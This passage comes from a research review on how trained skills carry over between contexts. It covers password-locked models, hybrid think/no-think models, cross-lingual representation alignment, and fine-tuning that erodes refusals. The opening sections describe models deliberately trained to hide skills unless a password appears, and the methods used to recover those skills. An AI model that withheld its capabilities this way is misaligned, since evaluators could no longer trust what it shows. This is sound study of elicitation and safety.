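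Next, the team fine-tuned the locked model on good answers to prompts without the password. In programming and competition mathematics, a single good answer often restored most of the hidden skill, and 512 answers did little better than four. One worked solution can't teach a model competition mathematics, so it must have changed which of two existing ways of answering the model used.

The skill also returned in subjects that the good answers didn't cover. The team divided the mathematics problems by topic or difficulty and fine-tuned the model on 512 good answers from one part. Performance on the other parts recovered as fully as after fine-tuning on all parts together. In a model that the team had locked on both programming and mathematics, fine-tuning on either skill also unlocked the other. Results on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many academic subjects, depended more on which subject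 the answers came from.

Unlocking usually spread even when each part had its own password and the model had learned to answer badly if it saw the wrong one. Separate passwords were less reliable than a single shared one. The model did better when it saw no password and worse when it saw the right one, especially when the parts were hard to tell apart, as with levels of difficulty. It may have learned one switch between good and bad answers that several passwords operate.

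The lock also carried over to a subject that the team had left out of the locking data: without the password, the model still answered badly in that subject.

In one variation, the team used language as the cue, training a model to imitate the strong model on English problems and the weak one on Spanish problems, which also used a different notation for formulas. The model never saw a good answer in the Spanish format during this training, but a few such answers were then enough to make it solve Spanish problems well. A large improvement after a few examples in Swahili, or in a new harness, therefore suggests that the model already had the skill.

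Performance on two tasks was harder to recover. MMLU took a few hundred examples, probably because a single-letter answer contains much less information than a full solution. The other task was explaining the error in a faulty program. Fine-tuning on reference explanations by GPT-4 left the locked model well below its performance with the password, but fine-tuning on the strong model's explanations brought it close to that level. The skill was therefore recoverable, and the reference explanations were probably just hard for the model to imitate. Hou and colleagues sometimes found a similar advantage for answers from a copy of the model itself.

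Good answers to train on aren't always available, so Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning. In one version, the locked model attempted problems without the password, and the team trained it on its successes. This restored most of the skill in programming and in explaining errors. It worked less well in mathematics, where a model that imitates Pythia-1B rarely solves a problem and so has few successes to learn from.

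Naturally hidden skills may be harder to recover than skills deliberately locked behind a cue. These locks were easy to remove. Even fine-tuning on a few of the weak model's answers slightly improved performance on two of the four tasks, although a model could learn little from those answers. In an experiment with very small models, locks present from the start of training took two to four times as many examples to remove as locks added by fine-tuning. The team had also trained the strong behaviour directly, which may have made it easier to recover.

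### Think and no-think modes in released models

Many developers now build a cue of this kind into their models so that users can choose between long reasoning and a quick answer. In think mode, a Qwen3 model writes an opening marker, its reasoning, a closing marker and then its answer. In no-think mode, the template supplies both markers with nothing between them, and the model writes only the answer. Both modes use the same weights, and their prompts differ by only a few tokens.

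The cue has a large effect. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*, tested Qwen3-8B on the 30 problems of AIME 2024. The model solved 63% of them in think mode, where its answers averaged 11,394 tokens, and 24% in no-think mode, where they averaged 4,062.

But no-think mode doesn't fully suppress reasoning. Its answers were more than twice as long as those of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an older model without a think mode, which averaged 1,729 tokens. They also contained 184 words such as "wait" and "hmm", while the older model's answers contained none. The comparison is loose because the two models differ in much more than the presence of a think mode. Another language model classified 92–100% of the no-think answers from three Qwen3 models as containing reasoning, but this adds little if the prompts asked for step-by-step reasoning, as the published example did.

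A controlled experiment by Wang and colleagues gives better evidence. They trained three copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Base on 80,000 mathematics examples each. One copy received only answers with long reasoning, one received only short answers, and the third received a mixture, with a cue marking each type. In think mode, the third copy did about as well on MATH500 as the copy trained only on reasoning. In no-think mode, it scored 77.4% with 2,971 tokens per answer, while the copy trained only on short answers scored 53.1% with 430 tokens. The reasoning examples had clearly affected no-think mode, where the model was supposed to answer briefly. Training under a different cue raised accuracy in that mode by 24 points, but the longer answers are a failure of control for a developer who wants quick ones.

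### Making the separation cleaner

Four changes to the training data made no-think answers shorter: using more data (up to 140,000 examples), taking the long and short answers from different questions, moderately raising the share of short answers, and training on reasoning alone before introducing the mixture of long and short answers. With 20,000 examples, the last change cut the average no-think answer from 2,214 tokens to 870 on MATH500, and from 5,654 to 1,847 on AIME 2024. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model trained in this order can learn how to reason before it learns when to, but they haven't tested that explanation separately.

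Their final recipe combined the larger dataset with the two-stage order. The table gives results in no-think mode for Qwen2.5-7B models. MMLU-STEM is the science and mathematics part of MMLU.

| Training | MATH500 score | MATH500 tokens | MMLU-STEM score | MMLU-STEM tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instruction tuning | 75.4 | 641 | 66.3 | 427 |
| Mixed reasoning and short answers | 63.2 | 1,086 | 81.0 | 2,014 |
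| Final recipe | 63.6 | 586 | 60.6 | 957 |

The final recipe halved the length of answers on MATH500 without lowering the score, and the team describes it as maintaining accuracy. But the score on MMLU-STEM fell by 20 points, because the recipe removed much of the reasoning that had leaked into no-think mode and had been improving the answers there.

In *Path-Lock Expert*, the same team (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) later changed the model's architecture by giving each layer two copies of its feed-forward part, one for each mode. The modes share the rest of the model, including the attention mechanism that passes information between tokens. The cue selects one copy for the whole answer, so reasoning examples can change only the think-mode copy and the shared parts during fine-tuning.

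The team compared this design with the two-stage recipe, starting both from Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a version that was released without a think mode but still reasons at length. In no-think mode on AIME 2024, the new design averaged 4,101 tokens per answer, compared with 8,665 for the two-stage recipe, and used words such as "wait" 0.35 times per answer instead of 6.01. Its accuracy was also higher, at 44.7% compared with 35.3%, while think-mode accuracy was about 60% for both. The new design therefore separated the modes more cleanly and also gave better answers, a combination the earlier recipe did not achieve on MMLU-STEM. However, its no-think answers were still long for a mode meant to answer directly, and its accuracy in both modes was below the 63.3% that the starting model had scored in its normal mode.

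How much reasoning remained in no-think mode depended on the starting model. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the new design averaged 0.02 reflective words and 1,329 tokens per answer on AIME 2024. With the hybrid Qwen3-4B, it averaged 0.39 reflective words and 5,597 tokens. Wang and colleagues think the shared attention layers retain reasoning habits from earlier training. Answers can also be long without containing reflective words. On GPQA-Diamond, the version built on Qwen2.5-7B wrote no reflective words in no-think mode but averaged 3,857 tokens, almost 1,000 more than the model trained with the earlier recipe.

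### What RL in no-think mode adds

The leak makes it hard to interpret a higher score from a hybrid model trained in no-think mode. RL may have taught the model to solve more problems, or it may have made the model reason in no-think mode as it already could in think mode. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) call the second effect thinking leakage in *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*. They trained three Qwen3 models on mathematics with GRPO, always in no-think mode, and tested them on 90 AIME problems from 2022 to 2024, with two answers per problem.

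Training raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy in no-think mode from 17% to 43%, still far below the 74% that the untrained model scored in think mode. Training also lengthened the model's answers from 2,700 to 7,200 tokens and increased its use of reflective words from 1.3 to 13.0 per answer.

The team then measured how much the new answers resembled think-mode text. For each answer, they calculated the probability that the original model assigned to the answer's tokens after a think-mode prompt and after a no-think prompt. By this measure, a trained model's answer was more think-like than one of the original model's no-think answers in 94% of comparisons, compared with 50% expected by chance.

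They found a similar shift in the model's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next. Let $v$ be the average difference between the original model's activations in the two modes, measured on the same text. Let $\delta$ be the average change that training caused in no-think mode, again on the same text. The shift towards think mode is

$$\alpha = \frac{\delta \cdot v}{\|v\|^2}$$

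A value of 0 means no movement in that direction, and 1 means the full distance between the modes. Training moved the 8-billion-parameter model by 0.56, the 4-billion model by 0.40 and the 1.7-billion model by 0.21. In the largest model, the change at right angles to $v$ was about as large (0.58 of the length of $v$), so training did more than move the model towards think mode.

None of this proves the shift caused the gain, because a model that learned new methods might also write longer, more reflective answers. The team therefore changed the weights and activations directly.

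### Scaling the weight change

RL changes a model's weights from $W_0$ to $W_0 + \Delta W$. Zhu and colleagues multiplied the change by a factor $c$ and tested $W_0 + c\,\Delta W$ without further training. If the change points towards think mode, a larger $c$ should move the model further that way. The table gives results for Qwen3-8B in no-think mode after 67 training steps. "Finished" is the share of answers that ended within the limit of 32,768 tokens.

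| Factor $c$ | Accuracy (%) | Tokens per answer | Finished (%) | Answers with a closing marker (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42.8 | 7,700 | 100 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 57.2 | 10,500 | 97 | 6 |
| 2 | 69.4 | 14,200 | 90 | 19 |
| 3 | 72.2 | 19,200 | 82 | 51 |
| 4 | 61.1 | 24,700 | 59 | 54 |
| 5 | 41.7 | 28,400 | 34 | 41 |

Tripling the change brought accuracy close to the think-mode score of 74%. The effect was larger early in training. After 15 steps, the model scored 19% in the normal way, but multiplying the change by seven gave 68%. Fifteen steps of RL are unlikely to have taught the model to solve half of the AIME problems, so the update must have moved the model towards a skill it already had.

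The last column is the best evidence about where the update leads. In no-think mode the template has already closed the empty reasoning block, so another closing marker is unnecessary, and the reward doesn't depend on it. The original model never wrote one in 1,260 no-think answers. Across all the factors tested, the scaled models wrote it in 443 of 2,520 answers, once each. They used it to end reasoning they had written after the template's empty block, typically 91% of the way through the answer, compared with 92% in think mode.

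No scaled model beat think mode, and Zhu and colleagues count this as further support. It is weaker evidence than the closing markers. The team tried the scaling factors on the same 90 problems used for the final scores, and large factors push a model far outside its training. At the best setting, 18% of the answers ran out of tokens, so the best score might have been higher with a larger token limit.

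### Exchanging part of the activations

For the next test, the team looked for the part of the activations that separates the two modes. They ran the original model over the same answers twice, once after each kind of prompt, and recorded the differences in activations. At each layer, they took the average difference as one direction and added the seven directions with the most remaining variation. Each layer of Qwen3-8B outputs 4,096 numbers per token, so eight directions are a very small part of its output.

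While one model wrote an answer, a second model processed the same tokens. At nearly every layer, the team replaced the first model's component in these eight directions with the second model's and left everything else alone:

$$h_1 \leftarrow h_1 + QQ^{\top}(h_2 - h_1)$$

Here $h_1$ and $h_2$ are the two models' activations, and the columns of $Q$ are the eight directions. The team did this with the trained and untrained versions of Qwen3-8B, using each version in both roles. They also ran two controls, one exchanging eight random directions and the other exchanging the eight directions in which ordinary no-think activations vary most. The table shows the published accuracies converted to correct answers out of 180.

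| Model writing the answer | Directions exchanged | Correct answers | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | none | 34 | 2,700 |
| RL-trained | none | 74 | 7,000 |
| RL-trained | think directions | 44 | 4,200 |
| RL-trained | most variable directions | 65 | 6,200 |
| RL-trained | random directions | 75 | 6,900 |
| Untrained | think directions | 54 | 4,500 |
| Untrained | most variable directions | 44 | 3,100 |
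| Untrained | random directions | 38 | 2,800 |

RL added 40 correct answers. Putting the untrained model's values into the think directions removed 30 of them, or 75% of the gain. The reverse exchange gave the untrained model 20 more correct answers, or 50% of the gain, without changing its weights. Zhu and colleagues fixed the number of directions, the layers and the main comparison before they saw any results on the test problems, so those results didn't influence their choice of the eight directions. With only 180 answers per condition, the true shares could be quite different from 75% and 50%.

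The exchange shows that most of the gain depends on the directions that separate the modes, but the model may have learned some of what those directions carry during RL. If RL had taught it better ways to check its work, for example, some of that learning could use the same directions, and the exchange would remove it too.

The team also traced how the model detects the cue. Only a few of its attention heads, the units that make up the attention mechanism, attend strongly to the empty block of reasoning. When the team blocked that attention in the 5% of heads where it was strongest, the untrained 8-billion-parameter model moved 78% of the way towards think mode, compared with 3% for a random 5% of heads. These heads also carried much of the change from RL. Copying the output of a single head from the trained model into the untrained one produced 44% of the shift. The tests used recorded answers,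 so they measure shifts in activations, not gains in accuracy.

The reward seems to favour thinking slightly, even though it isn't defined in terms of thinking. Among answers to the same training question, correct ones ranked 3 percentile points higher than wrong ones in how closely they resembled think mode. A single simulated GRPO step moved the model slightly towards think mode, while the same step with the rewards shuffled within each group moved it slightly away. Small shifts towards think mode could add up over many steps.

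### An audit of more models and methods

A month earlier, Liu and Honavar (2026) reported a related test in *Thinking Leakage* on Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-4B and MiniCPM4.1-8B, a hybrid model from another developer. They trained the models in no-think mode by GRPO, by SFT on reasoning traces, and by self-distillation, in which a model learns from a frozen copy of itself. They tested each condition on 120 competition problems, with 16 answers to each problem.

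They used a single direction at one layer, the difference between the average activations of think-mode and no-think answers. By subtracting from a trained model exactly as much of this direction as training had added, they could see how much accuracy was lost. They define the leakage ratio as

$$\lambda = \frac{\text{trained accuracy} - \text{accuracy after subtraction}}{\text{trained accuracy} - \text{untrained accuracy}}$$

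In nine trained models the ratio ranged from 42% to 79%, and was about 50% for GRPO and 60% for SFT. These nine had all improved and moved towards think mode, so the range doesn't describe no-think training in general. Two others had lost accuracy and moved away from think mode. Undoing their shift, by adding the direction instead of subtracting it, raised their accuracy. If the method simply damaged the models, it should have lowered accuracy in these two as well. Matched changes along a random direction left accuracy almost unchanged, which is further evidence against simple damage.

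Liu and Honavar also added the direction to the untrained models. The best results recovered 92–110% of the largest gain from training, without any change to the weights. This is weak evidence that training added almost nothing new, because the best results for the two Qwen models came from adding twice the full distance between the modes, much further than GRPO had moved Qwen3-8B. When Liu and Honavar moved the untrained models only as far as training had, the gain was close to the loss from subtraction, differing by 2.6 points on average. The leakage ratio is therefore the better estimate of how much leakage contributed to the gain.

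Removing a single direction eliminated only 22% of the gain in Zhu and colleagues' trained model, compared with about half in the GRPO runs of Liu and Honavar's audit. Zhu and colleagues built their direction by comparing the same text after two prompts, so it captures only the cue. Liu and Honavar compared the different answers that the model wrote in each mode, so theirs also captures how reflective writing differs from plain writing. Subtracting their direction may discourage reflective writing more directly, and the measured share thus depends partly on what the researchers count as thinking.

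### What may be new, and what this means for transfer

Some of the gain doesn't look like leakage. Zhu and colleagues also added a think direction to the untrained model. At a dose where it used about as many reflective words as the trained model, it solved 29% of the problems, compared with the trained model's 43%. In the audit, too, adding the direction produced 1.5 to 1.9 times as many such words per point of accuracy as training did. Training may have taught the models to reason more efficiently. Testing this would require the untrained model's think-mode score at the same answer length. Its score of 74% was with at least 16,000 tokens, so we can't tell from it whether the trained model's 43% with 7,200 is an improvement.

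The evidence is also narrow. Zhu and colleagues studied one model family and 90 competition problems, and did the exchange only on the 8-billion-parameter model. The audit adds a second family but also uses only competition mathematics. In every case, as in the password-locked models, the skill existed before training, so these experiments don't show how far a newly learned skill would spread beyond the cue it was trained with.

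They do offer another explanation for one of the strongest results on transfer between subjects. In *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?*, RL on artificial logic puzzles improved Qwen3-4B's scores in mathematics and science. Qwen3-4B is a hybrid model, and the researchers measured its starting score on MATH-500 in no-think mode. Its answers to the puzzles grew longer during training, which could mean that it learned to search for solutions or that it went back to reasoning it already used in think mode. The random-reward control doesn't show which happened, because a reward unrelated to correctness wouldn't encourage either. Comparing the trained model with the untrained one in think mode, on the same benchmarks and with the same token limit, would help to show which explanation is right.

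## Evidence from inside the model

Zhu and colleagues traced most of the gain from no-think training to a few directions in the model's activations. Researchers have also examined models' internals to explain why a skill learned in one language appears in another. They usually hypothesize that a skill carries over when the model uses the same internal representations for both languages. If a Swahili problem and its English translation produce nearly the same activations in the model's middle layers, a weight change that improves the English answer should improve the Swahili one too.

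A single layer shows how this could work. Suppose the layer multiplies its input activations $h$ by a weight matrix $W$. One training step of size $\eta$ on an English example changes the weights by

$$\Delta W = -\eta \, e_{en} h_{en}^{\top}$$

Here $e_{en}$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output, so the step moves that output in the direction that reduces the English error. For a Swahili input, the same step changes the output by

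$$\Delta W h_{sw} = -\eta \, (h_{en} \cdot h_{sw}) \, e_{en}$$

The effect on the Swahili output is large if the English and Swahili activations point in similar directions, and zero if they are at right angles. But the output moves in the direction that the English example needed, which helps only if the Swahili example needs the same correction. Alignment, the similarity of activations for the same content in different languages, covers only the first condition. This is only a sketch, since real training involves many layers and steps, but it helps explain some of the contrary results.

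### Measuring alignment

To measure alignment, researchers run sentences and their translations through a model and compare the activations at each layer. Raw similarity is misleading because a model's activations tend to lie in a narrow cone, which makes even unrelated sentences look alike. Most studies therefore use similarity rankings. MEXA, a common score, counts a sentence and its translation as aligned if they are more similar to each other than either is to any other sentence in the other language.

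Liu and Niehues (2025), in *Middle-Layer Representation Alignment for Cross-Lingual Transfer in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, used a similar test on 35 languages. Activations from Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 identified the right translation less than half of the time on average. Accuracy was highest in the middle layers, and for languages with little available text it was less than half the average. They then fine-tuned both models on slot filling (picking out details such as the time or place from a request) in five languages and tested them in 25 others. The fine-tuned models did better in languages that had been better aligned in the middle layers before fine-tuning.

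*When English Isn't the Best Teacher* (2026) reports a similar correlation for in-context learning, in which a model learns from examples in its prompt without changing its weights. Alignment between two languages predicted transfer much better than linguistic similarity did, although the strength of the correlation varied by task and model.

The amount of training text could also explain these correlations. Models are trained on far more text in some languages than in others, and more text probably improves both alignment and performance. Ravisankar, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Can you map it to English?*, reduced this problem by comparing questions within one non-English language at a time. They took multiple-choice questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly in English and checked whether alignment was higher for those it also answered correctly in that language.

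The main measure, DALI, pairs each question with each of its answer options. A question counts as aligned if every pairing is more similar to its English equivalent than to the English question with a different option. Across eleven combinations of language and benchmark and three measures of alignment, successes had higher alignment than failures in 30 of 33 comparisons. Only 8 of the differences were statistically significant, and the comparisons overlap because the three measures use the same questions. The share of questions counted as aligned also depends on the measure. On Hindi story endings at layer 14, it was 92.9% with DALI and 64.9% with a stricter version.

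### Patching English activations into other languages

Activation patching tests whether a model's activations affect its output. Researchers run the model on one prompt, save its activations and insert some of them while the model processes another prompt. If the output changes, the inserted activations carry something that the rest of the model uses. *When Meanings Meet* (2026) uses this method to study whether prompts in different languages share concepts, such as "mill".

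Ravisankar and colleagues used activation patching on 148 reading questions that Llama answered correctly in English but not in Italian. For each question, they copied the activation at one layer and token position from the English run into the Italian run. Patching the last token in the last layer corrected almost every answer, but only because it carried over the English answer itself. Patching the next-to-last token at layer 14 of 32 was more informative, and it corrected 102 of the 148 answers.

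An English activation might also carry only the letter of the correct option. As a control, the team patched in activations from an unrelated English question with the same correct letter. Of the 102 corrections, 61 occurred only with the matching question, so these must have depended on something about its content.

The later layers can therefore use an English activation while the model processes Italian, and many of the Italian errors could still be corrected at layer 14. It is less clear that poor alignment caused these errors. The team had selected questions that the model got right in English, so the English activation may have contained the content of the right answer as well as a better representation of the question. The control rules out that the activation supplied the answer letter, but not that it supplied the answer's content. The answer letters were also the same in every language,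 so the model never had to express the result in Italian. And Llama could already answer these questions, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen to a skill that fine-tuning had just added.

Experiments that add a direction to a model's activations give similar evidence. For each of five languages, *PRISM* (2026) estimated directions that make a tool-calling behaviour more or less common, then tested them in the other four. In a Llama model, a direction raised the rate of the behaviour by 24.3 points in its own language and by 13.8 points in the others. In a Qwen model, the effect was no smaller in the other languages (63.7 points) than in the direction's own (59.4 points). Transfer was strongest between Spanish and Portuguese, whose directions were the most similar, and weakest for English and Hindi.

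### Alignment without transfer in a toy world

Natural languages differ in too many ways for researchers to control alignment precisely, so *mOthello* (Hua, Yun and Pavlick, 2024) uses invented languages that describe games of Othello, a board game played on an 8×8 grid. Each language has its own tokens for the same moves. Some use one token per move, some use one to three, and some name the row and column separately. The team trained small models to read the moves so far and predict a legal next move in the same language.

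To measure alignment, they trained a probe on games in one language and tested it on games in another. The probe is a small network that predicts the state of the board from the model's activations. It can be accurate in the second language only if the model represents the board in the same way in both. The table gives the percentage of squares the probe predicted correctly when the two languages shared zero to four tokens, which the team called anchor tokens.

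| Language pair | 0 shared | 1 shared | 2 shared | 4 shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One token per move in both | 53 | 82 | 97 | 97 |
| One token per move; one to three tokens | 47 | 47 | 73 | 97 |
| One token per move; row and column | 51 | 59 | 67 | 97 |

Without shared tokens, the models mostly learned separate representations of the same board. Four shared tokens were enough for nearly perfect alignment.

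To test transfer, Hua and colleagues first trained models on games that all began with the same three moves, which left room for improvement. They then fine-tuned the models on games with varied openings, in one language only. Performance rose in that language but fell in the other. This happened even when eight shared tokens had aligned the two languages closely, so alignment was not enough to produce transfer.

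The model's use of the shared representation was also not enough for further training to carry over between languages. In a separate check on an aligned model, the team used a probe trained in one language to change the model's internal board while it processed the other language. Measured against the changed board, the predicted moves averaged 0.20 errors, compared with 0.19 when the team used the second language's own probe and about 2.7 without any change. An intervention can therefore work across two languages in the kind of model that doesn't pass on further training between them, which weakens any argument that successful patching shows trained skills will transfer.

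Transfer appeared when the team trained models to read moves in either language but always predict the next move in a third, shared set of tokens. Fine-tuning in one language then improved the other, by the same amount when both used one token per move and by somewhat less in the more complicated pairs. The single-layer sketch suggests this is because both languages need the same correction when they share output tokens. With separate output tokens, the correction for one language may mostly raise the probability of that language's tokens, which doesn't help in the other.

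Mathematics training may benefit from something similar, since the final number is usually the same in every language and Dobler and colleagues' models often kept reasoning in the training language. But the toy languages have fewer than 180 tokens each, and real models do transfer skills without a fully shared output. The experiment shows that transfer can fail despite alignment, but not how often it does in practice.

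### Raising alignment in real models

If alignment causes transfer, raising it should improve transfer. Liu and Niehues tested this by alternating ordinary fine-tuning steps with steps that made middle-layer activations more similar for translations and less similar for other sentence pairs. The table compares this method with ordinary fine-tuning. Retrieval is the percentage of translations identified correctly, averaged over layers. The transfer score, measured on languages without task training, is F1 (a measure of accuracy) for slot filling and COMET (an automatic quality score) for translation from English.

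| Model and task | Retrieval, ordinary | Retrieval, with alignment | Transfer, ordinary | Transfer, with alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, slot filling | 39.4 | 73.2 | 60.2 | 61.7 |
| Qwen 2.5, slot filling | 20.9 | 20.5 | 53.5 | 55.3 |
| Llama 3, translation | 55.3 | 84.5 | 79.6 | 80.7 |
| Qwen 2.5, translation | 38.8 | 75.6 | 76.9 | 76.9 |

Transfer improved in three of the four cases, which is the best evidence from a fine-tuned skill that supports the hypothesis. But the size of the improvement had little to do with the change in alignment. Qwen gained most in slot filling, where its average retrieval score didn't rise, and gained nothing in translation, where retrieval almost doubled. The retrieval scores for translation may be too high, because some test sentences also appeared in the training data. In slot filling, the five languages that received alignment training gained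 4 to 5 points, while the ten others gained 0.4 on average. The extra training also exposed the models to text in those five languages, which could explain part of their gain.

Veitsman, Liu and Schütze (2026), in *Why Better Cross-Lingual Alignment Fails for Better Cross-Lingual Transfer*, found even less benefit in XLM-R, a 270-million-parameter model that classifies text instead of writing it. They aligned four pairs of languages, such as English and Kazakh, at the level of sentences, tokens or both. They then fine-tuned the model in English to label parts of speech or classify sentences by topic, and tested it in nine other languages. With full fine-tuning, no alignment method changed average accuracy by more than 4 points.

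The result was different when they froze the aligned model and trained only a final layer. Sentence-level alignment raised accuracy in sentence classification by 10 to 15 points from a baseline of 72%. This fits the hypothesis, because a classifier trained on fixed, shared representations should work in every language that shares them. However, the best result, 87%, was no better than the 88% from full fine-tuning without alignment. Sentence-level training may also have made the representations more useful for classification in general, including in English, which wasn't among the test languages.

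Veitsman and colleagues explain the lack of benefit by comparing the alignment gradient with the task gradient. The two were often nearly at right angles, especially for part-of-speech tagging, and sometimes pointed in opposite directions. Fine-tuning could then undo some of the alignment. This can only be part of the explanation, because a task gradient at right angles to the alignment gradient would leave the alignment mostly intact. And in sentence classification, where the two gradients agreed better, full fine-tuning still showed almost no benefit from alignment.

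von Rad, Stenetorp and Lu (2026), in *Alignment without Transfer*, raised alignment during pretraining by changing only the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. A tokenizer built for 419 languages has little vocabulary left for each, so it breaks words into many small pieces. The team compared it with tokenizers built for 20, five or two languages, training 39 models with a billion parameters each on one or two languages. Better tokenizers improved alignment in the first half of the network. For English and German, MEXA first reached 0.90 at layer 13 of 16 with the 419-language tokenizer, and at layer 11 with the five-language one.

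The models also stored more facts in shared neurons. When the team switched off the neurons that mattered most for a fact in one language, recall of that fact in the other language got worse too. They divided this damage by the damage from switching off the neurons that mattered most in the other language itself, after correcting both for general effects on recall. For English and French, the ratio rose from 0.34 with the 419-language tokenizer to 0.56 with the two-language one. The ratio can also rise when cross-language damage falls. For German, both kinds of damage shrank with better tokenizers, but the damage from switching off the language's own neurons shrank more.

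Transfer nevertheless stayed about the same. The team defined transfer as the reduction in prediction error on a language from also training the model on English, compared with training it on the same amount of that language alone. Averaged over German, French, Arabic and Chinese, adding English raised the error slightly, by 0.2% with the 419-language tokenizer and 0.7% with the five-language one. The difference between the tokenizers was not statistically significant. Transfer varied more by language than by tokenizer, and French benefited most.

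One reason may be that the later layers were already well aligned with every tokenizer. Von Rad and colleagues found that a better tokenizer let the model retrieve facts in earlier layers, which would raise alignment there without much increasing what the languages share in later layers. Their measure of transfer is also quite different from fine-tuning, because it covers the prediction of all text, and a model trained on two languages must divide its capacity between them. A specific skill might benefit from better alignment even if average prediction doesn't improve. The team also trained only one model for each configuration.

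### Separately trained models

Models can develop similar representations even if they have never shared weights or data. Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, studied small models that had each read only one language. They collected the activations for translated sentences from two models, as the rows of matrices $X$ and $Y$, and looked for the rotation $W$ that brought them closest together:

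$$W^{*} = \arg\min_{W^{\top}W = I} \|XW - Y\|^2$$

A rotation, which here can include a mirror image, turns all the activations together and keeps the angles between them. After rotation, the nearest activation in the other model belonged to the right translation 88.7% of the time, up from 0.2% before.

The team then patched activations between models. While a German model completed a sentence about one country's capital, they replaced its activations for the country's name with an English model's rotated activations for a different country. This made the inserted country's capital more probable in 85% of cases. The team describes these cases as flipped predictions, though the German model's top answer could stay the same, and random activations succeeded about half of the time. Across five languages, the rate was 66–85%, compared with 76–98% when the inserted activations came from the same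 model.

So the models organise these facts in compatible ways, but this doesn't mean that training one would improve the other. They share no weights, and a weight change copied from the English model to the German one would act on activations with a different orientation. Inserting English activations without the rotation did worse than chance. Similarity measures that ignore rotation can therefore be high even where a weight change could not carry over.

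These experiments also concern facts, which may behave differently from skills. *Skill Issue* (2026) cites research suggesting that models that give the same fact in two languages have often stored it twice. If so, a correct answer in both languages doesn't even show that the model shares the fact between them.

### Tracing a fine-tuned skill between languages

The correlations help predict which languages a model will do well in, and patching shows that a model can use activations from one language while it works in another. mOthello shows that a model can have aligned representations without transferring what it learns from further training to other languages. None of these studies traced a newly trained skill from the weight change caused by training in one language to the gain in another.

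The single-language models of Dobler and colleagues would be well suited to testing whether shared representations explain transfer. Training in Bengali produced the best transfer to Chinese in two of their models, while training in Swahili transferred substantially worse than training in other languages. An explanation based on shared representations should account for both results.

Researchers could compare a model's activations on English problems before and after English training to find the directions in which they changed. They could then swap the activations along only those directions between the two versions as they solve Swahili problems, much as Zhu and colleagues did between think and no-think mode. If this removed most of the Swahili gain from the trained version and gave much of it to the earlier version, while swapping along random directions did neither, the skill would depend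 on changes the two languages share. Repeating the test with Bengali training and Chinese problems would show whether languages with better transfer share more of the change.

That test would not show whether better alignment before training leads to more transfer. To find out, researchers could align some languages with English before training the model on an English-only task. A control model would train on the same sentences with the translations mismatched, so that it had equal exposure to each language without the alignment. If the aligned model then improved more on the task in those languages, and both models improved equally in English, alignment would be the likely cause.

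## Values and skills compared under the same change of context

Fine-tuning can change a model's values as well as its skills. For example, a chat model trained to solve mathematics problems may also refuse fewer harmful requests, and both changes may depend on the prompt. To compare how far the two changes carry over to a new context, researchers need to measure both in the same model after the same training. If the skill and the value come from different studies, differences between models, data and tests could also explain the result.

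### Mathematics and refusals under five templates

Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, made this comparison with the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2-Chat, which Meta had already trained to refuse harmful requests. They fine-tuned it on GSM8K's grade-school word problems, which contain nothing harmful, using five prompt templates:

- Plain text has minimal wording and no chat markers.
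- Alpaca text uses the instruction wording of Alpaca, an earlier fine-tuned model, also without chat markers.
- Plain chat puts the user's message between the markers that Llama 2-Chat learned to expect.
- Alpaca chat puts the Alpaca wording between those markers.
- Safe chat is plain chat with Meta's recommended safety prompt in front.

The team trained a separate copy of the model with each of the five templates and tested every copy with all five. They measured skill as the percentage of GSM8K problems solved. For the value trait, they used 400 harmful requests from their own test set, DirectHarm4, and measured the percentage of answers that GPT-4 rated 5 out of 5 for harmfulness. The table gives both percentages for the model trained with the plain chat template, averaged over three runs.

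| Test template | Mathematics, before | Mathematics, after | Harmful answers, before | Harmful answers, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain chat | 20.3 | 33.4 | 2.8 | 11.0 |
| Safe chat | 6.5 | 30.0 | 0.0 | 1.1 |
| Alpaca chat | 20.6 | 24.7 | 4.8 | 20.5 |
| Plain text | 15.3 | 25.1 | 11.8 | 34.1 |
| Alpaca text | 9.1 | 20.8 | 16.3 | 33.5 |

Under the training template, mathematics rose by 13.1 points and harmful answers by 8.3. With safe chat, mathematics rose by 23.5 points and harmful answers by 1.1. With Alpaca chat, mathematics rose by 4.1 points and harmful answers by 15.8. Judged by gains in points, the skill and the value seem to carry over in opposite ways.

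Most of this contrast disappears when each rise is divided by the rise from direct training, in which Lyu and colleagues trained the model with the test template itself. The next table shows these ratios.

| Test template | Mathematics, share of direct rise | Harmful answers, share of direct rise |
|---|---|---|
| Safe chat | 0.87 | 0.06 |
| Alpaca chat | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| Plain text | 0.56 | 0.79 |
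| Alpaca text | 0.47 | 0.42 |

With the two Alpaca templates, the skill and the loss of refusals carried over to about the same extent. The ratio in points looked so different for Alpaca chat because training directly with that template raised harmful answers by 41.7 points but mathematics by only 12.5. Only safe chat shows a very large gap, and its prompt asks the model to be safe and doesn't mention arithmetic.

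The safety prompt worked only if the model hadn't been fine-tuned with it. After training with safe chat, the model gave harmful answers to 18.1% of the requests under that template, up from 0%. Lyu and colleagues therefore recommend fine-tuning without a safety prompt and adding one when people use the model. This also worked for GPT-3.5 Turbo. When tested with the safety prompt, it gave harmful answers to 27.0% of the requests after training with that prompt and 4.5% after training with plain chat. Its mathematics scores were almost the same (73.1% and 72.4%).

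The skill sometimes failed to carry over. A model trained with Alpaca text and tested with plain text solved 6.1% of the problems, compared with 15.3% before training. The model trained with Alpaca chat also scored lower in mathematics than before training in two tests. In all three cases, harmful answers, a side effect of the training, still rose by 5 to 8 points. The scores can't show whether the models calculated worse or gave answers in a form the scoring program didn't accept.

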